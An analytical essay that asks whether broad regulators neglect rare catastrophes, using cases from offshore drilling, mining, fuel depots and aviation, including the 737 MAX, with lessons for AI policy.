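# Do broad regulatory fields neglect or help govern rare catastrophes? Historical cases and their lessons for AI policy

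## Broad regulators, rare catastrophes and how to read the cases

The legal scholar Julia Black defines regulation as the organised attempt to manage risks or behaviour for a publicly stated purpose. Her *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (2014) compared five disasters that regulators existed to prevent. A regulatory field is all the people and bodies involved in regulating one industry or activity. In banking, for example, the field includes the supervisors, the legislators who fund and instruct them, and the compliance staff inside the banks.

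Most regulatory fields spend most of their effort on routine harm, the frequent, smaller harm that a regulator can count every year, such as falls from ladders, contaminated food and unsuitable mortgages. A tail risk, by contrast, is the risk of an event that is very unlikely in any one year but would do enormous harm. The name refers to the far end, or tail, of a probability distribution.

Size alone does not distinguish a catastrophe from an accumulation of smaller harms. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, point out that smoking kills about 400,000 Americans a year, yet nobody calls this a catastrophe because the deaths come from many separate risks. A natural disaster that killed as many people would be a monumental catastrophe. One of Black's five disasters was also the sum of many separate harms rather than a single event. Poor building practice in New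 Zealand produced thousands of leaky homes, with estimates of the total loss as high as NZ$11.3 billion.

How much harm counts as "enormous" is partly a matter of choice. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reserves "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. Apart from pandemics, almost nothing in the history of regulation would qualify. Eleven people died when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig blew out in 2010, and a bank failure kills nobody directly. Learning from past regulators therefore requires a looser definition, under which most of the evidence comes from events far smaller than the ones that worry people most.

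A broad mandate is a legal duty covering many kinds of harm or many goals. A workplace inspectorate responsible for both ladders and coal mines has many harms to prevent but one goal, safety. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill, also sold the drilling leases and collected the royalties, so some of its duties conflicted with safety.

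A large regulatory field built mostly around routine harm may weaken the governance of rare catastrophes, strengthen it or do neither. Routine duties may take staff, time or attention away from tail risks, which is called crowding out. Routine work may instead build shared capacity, meaning people, data, powers and equipment that can also be used in a catastrophe. Or breadth may matter little compared with an agency's internal design and the politics around it.

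AI policymakers now have to decide whether broad regulators should handle catastrophic risk or whether it needs a separate body devoted to it. The same legislatures, and sometimes the same offices, deal with biased hiring software, privacy, competition between AI firms, security, and the possibility of a catastrophe caused by the most capable systems. Several of these harms occur daily, and the people affected complain. An AI catastrophe has not occurred, and experts disagree about how likely one is. In 2022, Phillips-Robins knew of no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment that tried to estimate the value of regulating misaligned AI. The case for a separate body is stronger if regulators with broad mandates neglect rare dangers. But if routine work builds the capacity to handle those dangers, a separate body might lack the staff and information it would need in a catastrophe.

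### Why neglect can look like success

Suppose ordinary accidents in an industry kill 100 people every year, and a single large event, with a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year, would kill 40,000. The large event would kill an average of 40,000 ÷ 200 = 200 people a year, twice as many as ordinary accidents. Unless it is much harder to prevent, it deserves at least as much of the regulator's effort as they do.

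Now suppose the regulator ignores the larger danger. Each year has a 99.5% chance of passing without a catastrophe, so if the years are independent, a decade has about a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰). After a decade without one, the regulator looks successful. It may even look excellent if the effort it saved went into reducing ordinary deaths from 100 to 80. An official with a thirty-year career has an 86% chance of retiring before a catastrophe happens.

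A more careful regulator might halve the chance of the event, to 1 in 400. That would save 100 lives a year on average, as many as eliminating ordinary accidents altogether. But the chance of a decade without the event would rise only from 95.1% to 97.5%, a difference no observer could detect. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give a similar example from American counterterrorism. If it cut the risk of another attack on the scale of September 11 from 10% to 5% over the following decade, that was a major accomplishment, but nobody could know it had happened. They add that politicians naturally respond by doing little, because a disaster is unlikely to happen during any particular politician's time in office.

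Waiting longer for better statistics does not solve this, because the world changes in the meantime. European insurance rules use a yearly bankruptcy risk of 1 in 200 as their benchmark, and Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, observes that 200 years ago the Napoleonic Wars were just ending and nobody had invented the car. Even in a perfectly stable world, evidence would accumulate slowly. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 has a 37% chance of not occurring in two centuries, and ruling out a risk that high with 95% confidence would take about 600 years without the event.

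The example also understates the problem by fixing the size of the event. The sizes of real catastrophes tend to have fat tails, with extreme outliers much more common than under a bell curve. The Exxon Valdez tanker spilled an estimated 257,000 barrels of oil in 1989. The Deepwater Horizon spill released 4.9 million, nearly twenty times as much. The September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, while the deadliest earlier terrorist attack on American soil had killed 168. A regulator who prepared for a repeat of the worst event on record would have been badly underprepared both times.

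This arithmetic does not depend on how broad a regulator's mandate is. A body responsible only for the rare event would also go decades without one, and its budget would be an easy target throughout. Phillips-Robins lists further reasons for neglect that apply to narrow and broad bodies alike. People tend to ignore small probabilities. Protection from disaster is a public good, so everyone has an incentive to let others pay for it. Voters do not reward spending against a disaster half a century away. The US Supreme Court has allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. A broad mandate adds other work that produces results every year. So a broad regulator's neglect of a tail risk does not by itself show that breadth was the cause.

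### Four tests for every case

Four questions help to separate crowding out from its rivals, and they apply in the same form to banks, refineries, reactors, epidemics and hurricanes.

1. Did the regulator know of the danger before the event, or have good reason to know?
2. Did it have legal authority over the danger?
3. Did routine work take the resources that the danger needed?
4. Would a narrower body have done better?

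A "no" to the first question suggests that the regulator honestly misjudged the risk, and a "no" to the second suggests that it lacked the necessary powers. If the regulator knew of the risk, had the authority to act and still did too little, the third question distinguishes crowding out by routine work from a shortage of money or pressure from industry and politicians. The fourth question is about the remedy, and its answer can be "no" even where routine work clearly got in the way.

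Few of the cases will have a single clear cause. Van der Heijden (2022), in *Regulatory failure*, coded 38 articles on cases of regulatory failure and found weak enforcement in 18 of them, flawed design in 16, capture by private interests in 12 and under-resourced regulators in 11. Half the articles reported four or more causes, and only three reported just one.

The first test is the easiest to get wrong, because everyone who applies it already knows the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured this hindsight effect. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to half an hour of evidence about a drawbridge in Duluth. Paying an operator to watch the bridge through the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the instructions the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above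 10%. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 6 of its 25 members (24%) chose to hire. The others heard nearly identical evidence as a trial after a flood, and 29 of 51 (57%) decided that the city should have hired. Half of this second group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes. The warning made almost no difference, as 14 of the 25 who heard it found against the city, compared with 15 of the 26 who didn't.

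The sample was small, and a trial may make people more inclined to blame than a planning meeting does. Still, a gap of that size that persisted despite an explicit warning is reason to distrust any claim that people "should have known" if it is based only on the fact that the event happened. Better evidence comes from what people wrote beforehand, read alongside the other warnings that the same decision-makers received and that came to nothing.

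Sometimes only part of a disaster is predictable. In 2005 a cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England. According to Black, the circumstances that led to the release were predictable, but the violence of the explosion was not, and investigators still could not explain it by the end of their work. One could fairly blame a regulator for the leak, but much less for underestimating the blast.

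For the second test, offshore drilling shows how missing powers and outside pressure can be mistaken for neglect. American law had fallen so far behind the industry that it did not cover the techniques used in deep water. The MMS tried more than once to require a safety case, a document in which the operator shows how it will keep its installation safe, but industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked it each time. The agency therefore knew about this gap and tried to close it. Its record elsewhere was worse. Some of its pay schemes rewarded officials for issuing licences quickly, and its own environmental scientists reported that managers expected every assessment to end in approval. Because one agency can act in both ways, the tests work better on particular decisions than on whole institutions.

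Before the explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, the government had both merged the specialist mines inspectorate into the much larger Department of Labour and cut its funding, so the case doesn't give a clear "yes" to the third test. Black reports that the department paid too little attention to health and safety after the merger. The inspectors' managers were generalists who did not understand mine inspection, and they limited trips to mines on the North Island because the money came out of the South Island's budget. But the whole country had only two mining inspectors, and the funding cut would have hurt an independent inspectorate just as much. The MMS was also short of money, because Congress had kept its safety work on what the presidential commission on the spill called a "starvation diet".

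To establish crowding out, one has to show that the resources existed and went elsewhere. Board minutes, inspection hours and staffing records can show that. Crowding out is plausible, since Black found that regulators of major hazards tend to attend to what is happening "here and now" and put off dealing with what might happen, but this doesn't establish how often it decides the outcome.

The fourth test requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Van der Heijden notes that people tend to forget to ask "compared with what?" when they allege that a regulator failed, though they readily ask it when a regulator claims success. Governments often respond to alleged failures by reorganising regulators. After the oil spill, the US Department of the Interior divided the MMS into three bodies. Within five months of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan had announced that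 it would move nuclear safety out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Carrigan points out in *Structured to Fail?* (2017) that such reforms show what politicians believed, or what they found it useful to do. His comparison of a large set of US agencies gives the critics some support, since regulators that also do important non-regulatory work generally perform worse than other agencies. But he also finds that combining goals, even conflicting ones, can be better than dividing them, because the tasks behind the goals may depend on each other.

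Buncefield illustrates the problems of dividing oversight of a site between two regulators, in this case the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency. The site was a lower priority for the Executive than for the Agency, so the safety assessment came late, and this held up the Agency's own demands. The two regulators barely followed their agreement on working together, and their software could not exchange data. A fair version of the fourth test would assume that the imagined specialist has a realistic budget and has to work alongside other regulators with similar problems.

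### Choosing cases that can prove something wrong

Black chose her five cases because they were uncontroversial examples of regulatory disaster and each had been the subject of a thorough independent inquiry. That makes them a sensible choice for studying how regulation breaks down, but poor evidence on whether broad mandates cause disasters, because the sample leaves out every broad regulator that had no disaster.

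*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) uses an example from development economics to show how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had grown fast and tightly controlled organised labour, so many scholars concluded that controlling labour helped growth. When Geddes scored developing countries in general on the same scale, including slow growers, the relationship disappeared. Labour repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Choosing cases by region was also misleading. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation, but growth there was unusually high, so choosing that region was effectively choosing cases by their outcome.

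It is easy to make the same mistake about regulators. The US Federal Reserve before 2008, the MMS before 2010 and Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011 each had several missions, and critics blamed the combination in each case. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser remark that most government agencies concerned with catastrophes have many other roles. If nearly all regulators are broad, nearly all disasters will happen under broad regulators, even if breadth doesn't cause them.

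A disaster is also weaker evidence of bad regulation than it seems. If half of all regulators in the invented industry ignore the large event, which has a yearly chance of 1 in 200, and the other half have cut that chance to 1 in 400, then two-thirds of the disasters happen to negligent regulators and a third to careful ones. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, summarising work by Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, makes the same point about oil, that short of a ban, some risk of a spill remains even when regulation works perfectly. A decade without a disaster is even weaker evidence of good regulation, since it lowers the probability that a given regulator is negligent only from 50% to a little over 49%.

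The remedy is to add cases without a disaster. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises researchers to use only those negative cases in which the outcome was possible. An office that approves food labels could never have had a meltdown, so the absence of one tells us nothing about whether its structure works. A nuclear regulator whose plants survived a severe flood is a more useful case because a disaster could have happened. The comparison also needs narrow regulators, both those that coped and those that failed, because otherwise we can't separate the effects of breadth from the difficulty of the job.

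A record without disasters proves little, so a case counts as a success only if the hazard arrived and the safeguards held, or if there is direct evidence that the safeguards were in place and working. Collier and Mahoney (1996) argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that qualitative researchers need to attend to selection bias even if they do not care whether their findings generalise, so it matters even to someone studying a single disaster. A handful of well-chosen cases cannot measure how often breadth does harm, but one case can refute a general claim. One broad regulator that handled a rare catastrophe well refutes the claim that breadth always crowds out such work, and one narrow regulator that missed the one danger it was responsible for refutes the claim that a single mission is sufficient protection.

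## The view that broad mandates crowd out rare catastrophes

Careful supporters of this view claim only that broad mandates tend to crowd out work on rare catastrophes. They argue that when an agency has many duties, its staff drift towards work whose results others can see, even if everyone is honest and hard-working. This argument draws on an economic model of ordinary employment.

### An inspector with 100 hours

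Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay a flat wage even when they could measure and reward output. In their model, an agent works for a principal and decides how to divide attention between several tasks. Rewarding one task makes the agent work harder at it but draws attention away from the others. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may produce more items of worse quality, or wear out the machines.

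Suppose an inspector has 100 hours a month to divide between routine checks and studying how a plant's worst accident could happen. The benefit of each task grows with the square root of the hours she spends on it, so the first hours do the most good. An even split gives √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 units of benefit. Her agency then introduces a bonus for each violation she finds, worth about $10 per hour of routine checks. The accident study earns no bonus because nobody else can judge how well she did it. If she finds the two tasks equally tiring, even a tiny bonus is enough to make her spend all 100 hours on routine checks. She then finds twice as many violations, but the total benefit falls to √100 = 10, a loss of 29%.

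On a flat salary she would have no reason to prefer either task, so she could follow an instruction to divide her time evenly. She might also work fewer hours, but even if she halved them to 50, she would do as much good as she did with the bonus, because √25 + √25 = 10.

A bonus for every disaster-free year could reward the accident study too, but it would have to be very large. If the study would halve a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 200, the inspector would receive the bonus in 99.75% of years instead of 99.5%. Spending half her time on the study costs her $500 a month in other bonuses, or $6,000 a year, so the bonus for a disaster-free year would have to be $2.4 million (6,000 ÷ 0.0025) to make up for the loss. An inspector who never began the study would still collect it in 199 years out of 200.

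Holmstrom and Milgrom put the problem in general terms. Effort *t* brings the principal a benefit B(*t*) and costs the agent C(*t*). Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. With a single measure, the best contract maximises

B(*t*) − C(*t*) − ½*r*α²σ²

where *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance due to luck, and the agent chooses whatever effort suits her at that rate of pay. The last term is the cost of making her income a gamble. When luck dominates the measure, as it does with rare disasters, a strong reward costs more than it is worth. The employer then has to weaken the rewards for competing tasks as well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it for the agent's time.

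The model also implies that the employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewarding the first kind of work cannot draw time away from the second. This is the best theoretical argument for giving catastrophes to specialists, but it supports separate jobs, which a broad agency could create without losing any of its duties.

### From inspectors to agencies

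Governments rarely pay inspectors for each violation they find, but the legal scholar Eric Biber applied the same reasoning to US federal agencies, treating Congress as the principal. Congress can cut or raise an agency's budget, change its jurisdiction or call its head to an unpleasant hearing. These incentives are cruder than a bonus, but they also depend on what legislators can observe. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) concluded that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more easily measured ones. This can happen even if industry has no hold over the agency and its staff want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress cannot be sure that they do and has to judge them by results.

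Many agencies have conflicting goals. The Food and Drug Administration must approve new drugs quickly while keeping unsafe ones off the market, and the Federal Aviation Administration must encourage aviation while keeping it safe. For evidence of actual neglect, Biber cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson on the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings at the expense of drug distribution and other organised crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and carried less risk of corruption and scandal.

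Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which Congress originally told to protect water supplies and produce timber. Laws in 1960 and 1976 added goals such as recreation, wildlife and scenery. Timber is easy to count, but one researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking a single major bird species in one national forest could cost over $1 million a year. The Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. Biologists began warning in the 1970s that logging endangered the spotted owl and other species of old forests, but the Service was slow to collect information about them. In a 1990 survey, its employees said that it focused heavily on timber.

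This fits the theory well, but Biber acknowledges that pressure from congressional appropriations committees and President Reagan accounts for a significant part of the high timber output. Species also decline gradually, so the case supports the claim about measurement but doesn't test it on a sudden catastrophe.

An agency could in principle solve the problem by finding better measures of the neglected goal. Biber doubts that many will, because some goals cannot be measured and agencies tend to recruit people who believe in the existing mission, which makes them slow to take up a new one. He therefore considers three options for Congress. It can take back important decisions, though this uses up legislators' time. It can split the agency, though this is often impractical because the goals are entangled. Or it can order the agency to develop better information about the neglected goal, though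 staff may resist.

Congress can also have a second agency monitor the first. The second agency may only be able to comment, which takes little effort but is easy to ignore, or it may have the power to block decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service has something close to a veto when another agency's plans threaten an endangered species. Biber expects a veto to protect the neglected goal better than comments do, but also to cause more litigation and delay.

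An agency can hire more staff more easily than it can expand its leaders' attention. A board that meets for four hours a month has 48 hours a year, whether the agency employs 200 people or 5,000, and each new duty takes some of those hours. If the crowding-out view is right, rare catastrophes should get little space on the agendas of boards and ministers, even at agencies with plenty of money. The board agendas of Britain's bank supervisor before 2008 are therefore useful evidence.

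### Why voters and experience do not correct it

People usually notice when a regulator neglects a frequent harm, and they press for something better. According to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) of a lecture by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, societies can overcome even the overuse of shared resources, the "tragedy of the commons", if they learn from experience to act together. Rare catastrophes give them little or no experience to learn from. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, adds that the public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but less than experts do about rare catastrophes. An official who knows about such a danger may therefore find that almost nobody outside the profession is asking for action. Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is the best argument for taking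 precautions, though he warns that careless ones can create catastrophic risks of their own.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured how voters reward the two kinds of disaster spending. They matched federal spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how the spending affected the vote share of the president's party by comparing each county with itself over time and controlling for whatever affected the whole country in a given election.

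Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved credit probably doesn't explain the result. Yet each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and an additional project would probably save less per dollar. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

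Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. Of the 2,932 Americans in their 2021 survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. The survey also described a governor who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more disaster spending. The governor gained 3.3 times as much support when the money went to prevention as when it went to relief. People can be more generous in a survey than in a voting booth, but voters approved 9 of the 11 referendums (82%) that state legislatures held on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Over a similar period, they approved 75% of all referendums held by state legislatures.

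The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. Survey respondents knew what the governor had done, whereas a real governor's flood defences may get no coverage. Even voters who value prevention won't reward an official for work they don't know about, as proponents of the crowding-out view suppose. But if Gilens and colleagues are right, publicity might correct some of the neglect without a change to the agency's mandate.

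### The argument about AI

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, presents a version of this view about AI policy. The post describes most decision-makers as "busy regulating bias and deepfakes" while AI companies race to build systems more capable than humans in every area. It favors a better balance and does not dismiss the everyday harms.

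Part of the evidence is a keyword count of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them (34%). Only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 used the word "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". The search for exact words missed some relevant submissions. A reader used a language model to review all the submissions and found 108 (7%) that raised loss of control over AI or something similar, and the author added this figure to the post. Still, fewer than 1% explicitly discussed human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

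The count shows that few organisations wrote about the most extreme risks, but not that bias or deepfakes took their place. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* itself gives another explanation, that worried organisations censor themselves. Around ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would stop reading.

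The post also estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This is the impression of one advocate, who openly declares his interest. If it is correct, many of these policymakers fail the first of the four tests, because they don't know about the danger. Their other duties may be why nobody has managed to tell them, but showing that would require evidence from their appointment diaries.

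The post's remarks about the G7 group of large democracies are more relevant to this view, since a joint declaration has room for only a few priorities. Child safety was the main AI risk on the G7's agenda. The ministers' declaration left out loss of control but included cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so attention to an everyday harm had not crowded out every catastrophic one.

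### Would a narrow agency do better?

The main objection is that this reasoning predicts neglect of any goal that is hard to measure, including the goal of a body that exists only to prevent catastrophes. Its staff will still need something to show when the legislature sets the budget, and they can count reports, exercises and completed forms. An inspector with 100 hours to divide will still have reason to favor paperwork that headquarters counts over hard thinking that nobody can score. No US federal agency really has a single goal anyway, since, as Biber points out, Congress has given all of them duties on matters such as freedom of information, paperwork and the environment.

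Supporters of this view can reply that a broad mandate makes the problem worse, because it adds work that can be counted and people who complain when that work isn't done. A customer with an unsuitable mortgage may write to a legislator, but hardly anyone writes about a bank that has not yet failed. This is plausible, but evidence is needed to show how much worse breadth makes the problem.

The argument also assumes that the two kinds of work compete. If inspectors doing routine checks also find the corroded pipe that could destroy the plant, rewarding those checks protects against both routine harms and catastrophes, and Biber's theory gives no reason to expect neglect of either.

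Records of how regulators spend their hours and set their agendas could be used to test whether routine duties crowd out work on catastrophes. If they do, time spent on catastrophes should fall when a legislature adds routine duties without adding money, and recover when it removes them. If the time stays the same in both cases, something else is causing the neglect. The view would also be weaker if narrow agencies missed rare dangers as often as broad ones with similar budgets and powers. Carrigan's data about US agencies are somewhat relevant to that comparison. And if a broad regulator spent ample time on a danger and still misjudged it, crowding out cannot explain the failure.

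## The view that routine regulation builds capacity for catastrophes

The opposite view is that routine work creates most of what a regulator will need in a catastrophe. An agency cannot train hundreds of inspectors in the week of a disaster, but it can reassign staff it already employs, as Nigeria did in 2014 when it moved polio staff to an Ebola outbreak. Officials who regularly enter plants, demand documents and suspend licences know how far their legal powers reach and how to use them. Their visits also provide data on normal operation and build working relationships with engineers who may speak frankly when something goes wrong. People who have found an agency's everyday advice reliable are also more likely to follow its advice in an emergency.

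These advantages mostly help a regulator respond. For prevention, the important claim is that small events share causes with large ones, so a regulator can learn about catastrophes without waiting for one. In the invented industry with a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a large event, nobody could tell whether a careful regulator had halved the risk. But suppose every large event starts as a minor failure, 400 minor failures happen each year, and one in 80,000 escalates. The yearly risk is still 1 in 200 (400 ÷ 80,000). If the regulator halves the number of minor failures, the risk falls to 1 in 400. The drop from 400 failures to 200 is obvious within a year, because chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 40.

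This would also answer much of Biber's argument, since officials would have something to count. But the calculation fails if the large event can start in some other way, or if the remaining failures are the more dangerous ones. Commercial aviation has come closest to making it work.

### Learning from crashes that did not happen

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA (2021), other pilots had already reported the danger to their own company, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines.

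Pilots have a reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that can punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, therefore asked the space agency NASA to act as a third party. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that NASA had no regulatory or enforcement authority. NASA would receive and analyse the reports and remove anything that identified the people involved. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on this basis in April 1976. It accepts reports of near misses and other hazards from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, and has received more than 2 million so far, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

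The FAA acknowledges that voluntary reports have weaknesses. Many incidents go unreported, so the number of reports is not a reliable measure of how often a given type of incident happens. Even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and some people file a report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule.

Flight-data analysis fills some of these gaps. Airlines examine recordings from ordinary flights, including those on which the crew noticed nothing unusual. Since about 2008, a joint government-industry programme has combined such data with voluntary reports and other records. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations were contributing data to the programme by 2018.

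In one case, reports showed that the alarms warning pilots they were too close to the ground sometimes sounded when pilots saw no danger, and that crews were becoming desensitised to them. Analysts worked out what triggered the false warnings, and two changes reduced them without a crash having to happen first. In 2017, an airline crew voluntarily reported landing on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. They had seen only the taxiway lights because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. A crew that feared punishment might not have reported the mistake, leaving the same hazard for the next aircraft.

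### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Thirteen major accidents killed 841 people on US airlines between July 1994 and January 1997. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. The FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to pursue that goal. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its methods in AeroSafety World (2007). Membership was voluntary, but each organisation sent officials senior enough to commit it to action. Members could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

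CAST began with the three types of accident that killed the most people. One was "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. A team took ten well-documented cases, reconstructed the sequence of events in each, listed what had gone wrong at every step, and scored 106 possible remedies by how well they would have worked. A second team asked whether each remedy was technically feasible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public. CAST repeated the exercise for approach and landing accidents, which produced another 192 possible remedies, and was left with 13 projects.

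CAST took up turbulence only after it had started work on the types of accidents that killed the most people, and it used the same members and methods for both. This order matters for the dispute about crowding out because turbulence was the kind of frequent, visible harm that is supposed to push catastrophes off the agenda. It had killed only four people in 50 years but caused the largest share of serious injuries, especially among flight attendants.

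The FAA reports that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. Fatality risk is the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a set of slides hosted by the UN's civil aviation agency, shows how CAST calculates it:

fatality risk = (sum, over all accidents, of the share of people on board who died) ÷ (number of flights)

Each accident counts as the fraction of people on board it killed, so one that kills half of them counts as 0.5, whatever the size of the aircraft. From 1987 to 2000, 77 accidents added up to 43.9 full planeloads over about 118 million departures, a risk of roughly 1 in 2.7 million per flight. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives 13.9 planeloads for the following period. The annual average fell from 3.1 planeloads to 0.6, before allowing for any growth in traffic.

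Results differ on other measures. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that the rate of fatal accidents per departure fell about 65% over the ten years. This measure, which counts a crash that kills one person the same as a crash that kills 200, was closer to what the commission had asked for. *Detailed Information on the FAA Aviation Safety Assessment*, a White House review, lists a 2007 rate more than twice the FAA's target. The FAA replaced the measure in 2008. CAST's figure for 2007, a 73% reduction, was a model's estimate of the risk its projects had removed, not a count of deaths.

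Crashes had also become so rare that luck strongly affected the totals. The statistician Arnold Barnett, in *Airlines as Baseball Players*, found that the death risk per flight was 85% lower in 2007–09 than in 1994–96. He then tried to remove the effect of luck by counting near misses. If 2% of the most serious runway incursions end in a fatal collision, and the collision kills half the passengers on one airliner, each incursion counts as a hundredth of a full crash even when nobody is hurt. He and three students applied this reasoning to about 5,000 incidents and accidents. The adjusted risk fell 57%, from 1 in 6.3 million flights in 1995 to 1 in 14.8 million in 2007. The adjustments required judgement, and Barnett warns that none is self-evidently correct. Flying became much safer on any of these measures, but the largest drops probably reflect some good luck.

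CAST's share of the improvement is harder to determine because the FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations, and no comparable group of airlines went without the programme.

A sceptic could add that aviation's learning system was a response to disasters. The reporting system followed Flight 514, and CAST followed 13 major accidents in 30 months. An industry that has a fatal crash every few months can study its catastrophes directly. A regulator cannot do that for a catastrophe with a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. CAST's data also leave out security events, which would exclude the hijackings of September 11, 2001. Nobody could have predicted those attacks from reports of misread clearances and faulty alarms. The aviation record is therefore good evidence about familiar accidents, but much weaker evidence about events that are rarer or less familiar.

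### What the system missed in the 737 MAX

The FAA published its account of two decades of progress in August 2018. Less than three months later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Both crashes began with the failure of a single sensor. The aircraft's new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) notes that relying on one sensor violated basic engineering principles and an FAA requirement. When the sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, the software forced the nose down and the pilots could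 not counteract it.

Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA had authorised a unit of Boeing employees to do some of the certification work on its behalf. Supporters of routine regulation value this kind of working relationship because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but it also leaves the regulator dependent on what the manufacturer tells it. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing model.

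The House committee's investigators were harsher, accusing Boeing of concealing information. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes their finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The FAA had the legal authority to refuse certification, and no other American body could certify the aircraft. These findings suggest that the FAA failed more because it lacked information and deferred to Boeing than because routine work crowded out attention to catastrophic risks. They also show that close relations with industry can weaken a regulator.

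A large reporting system was of little help here. The MAX had entered service only in 2017, so small MCAS failures had had little time to accumulate, and reports about other aircraft could not reveal a flaw in software that those aircraft did not have. The official statistics also left out both crashes, because they cover US-owned carriers and foreign airlines were flying the planes. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), a federal progress report, gives 0.65 deaths per 100 million people on board in the fiscal year that included both crashes, far below the FAA's ceiling of 5.9.

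A certification reform law that Congress passed in 2020 allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA continued to delegate work to these employees. In 2021 the Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify the next serious problem in Boeing's unit, and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. In 2026 the FAA announced a single organisation to lead safety management across the agency, work previously split among five parts of it.

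Small events can warn of a disaster only if they are frequent, people report them, and their causes resemble those of the disaster. MCAS failed at least the first and third conditions. The third is easy to overlook when incident rates are low. A low rate of ordinary injuries, for example, can mislead people about the risk of an explosion because the two can have different causes.

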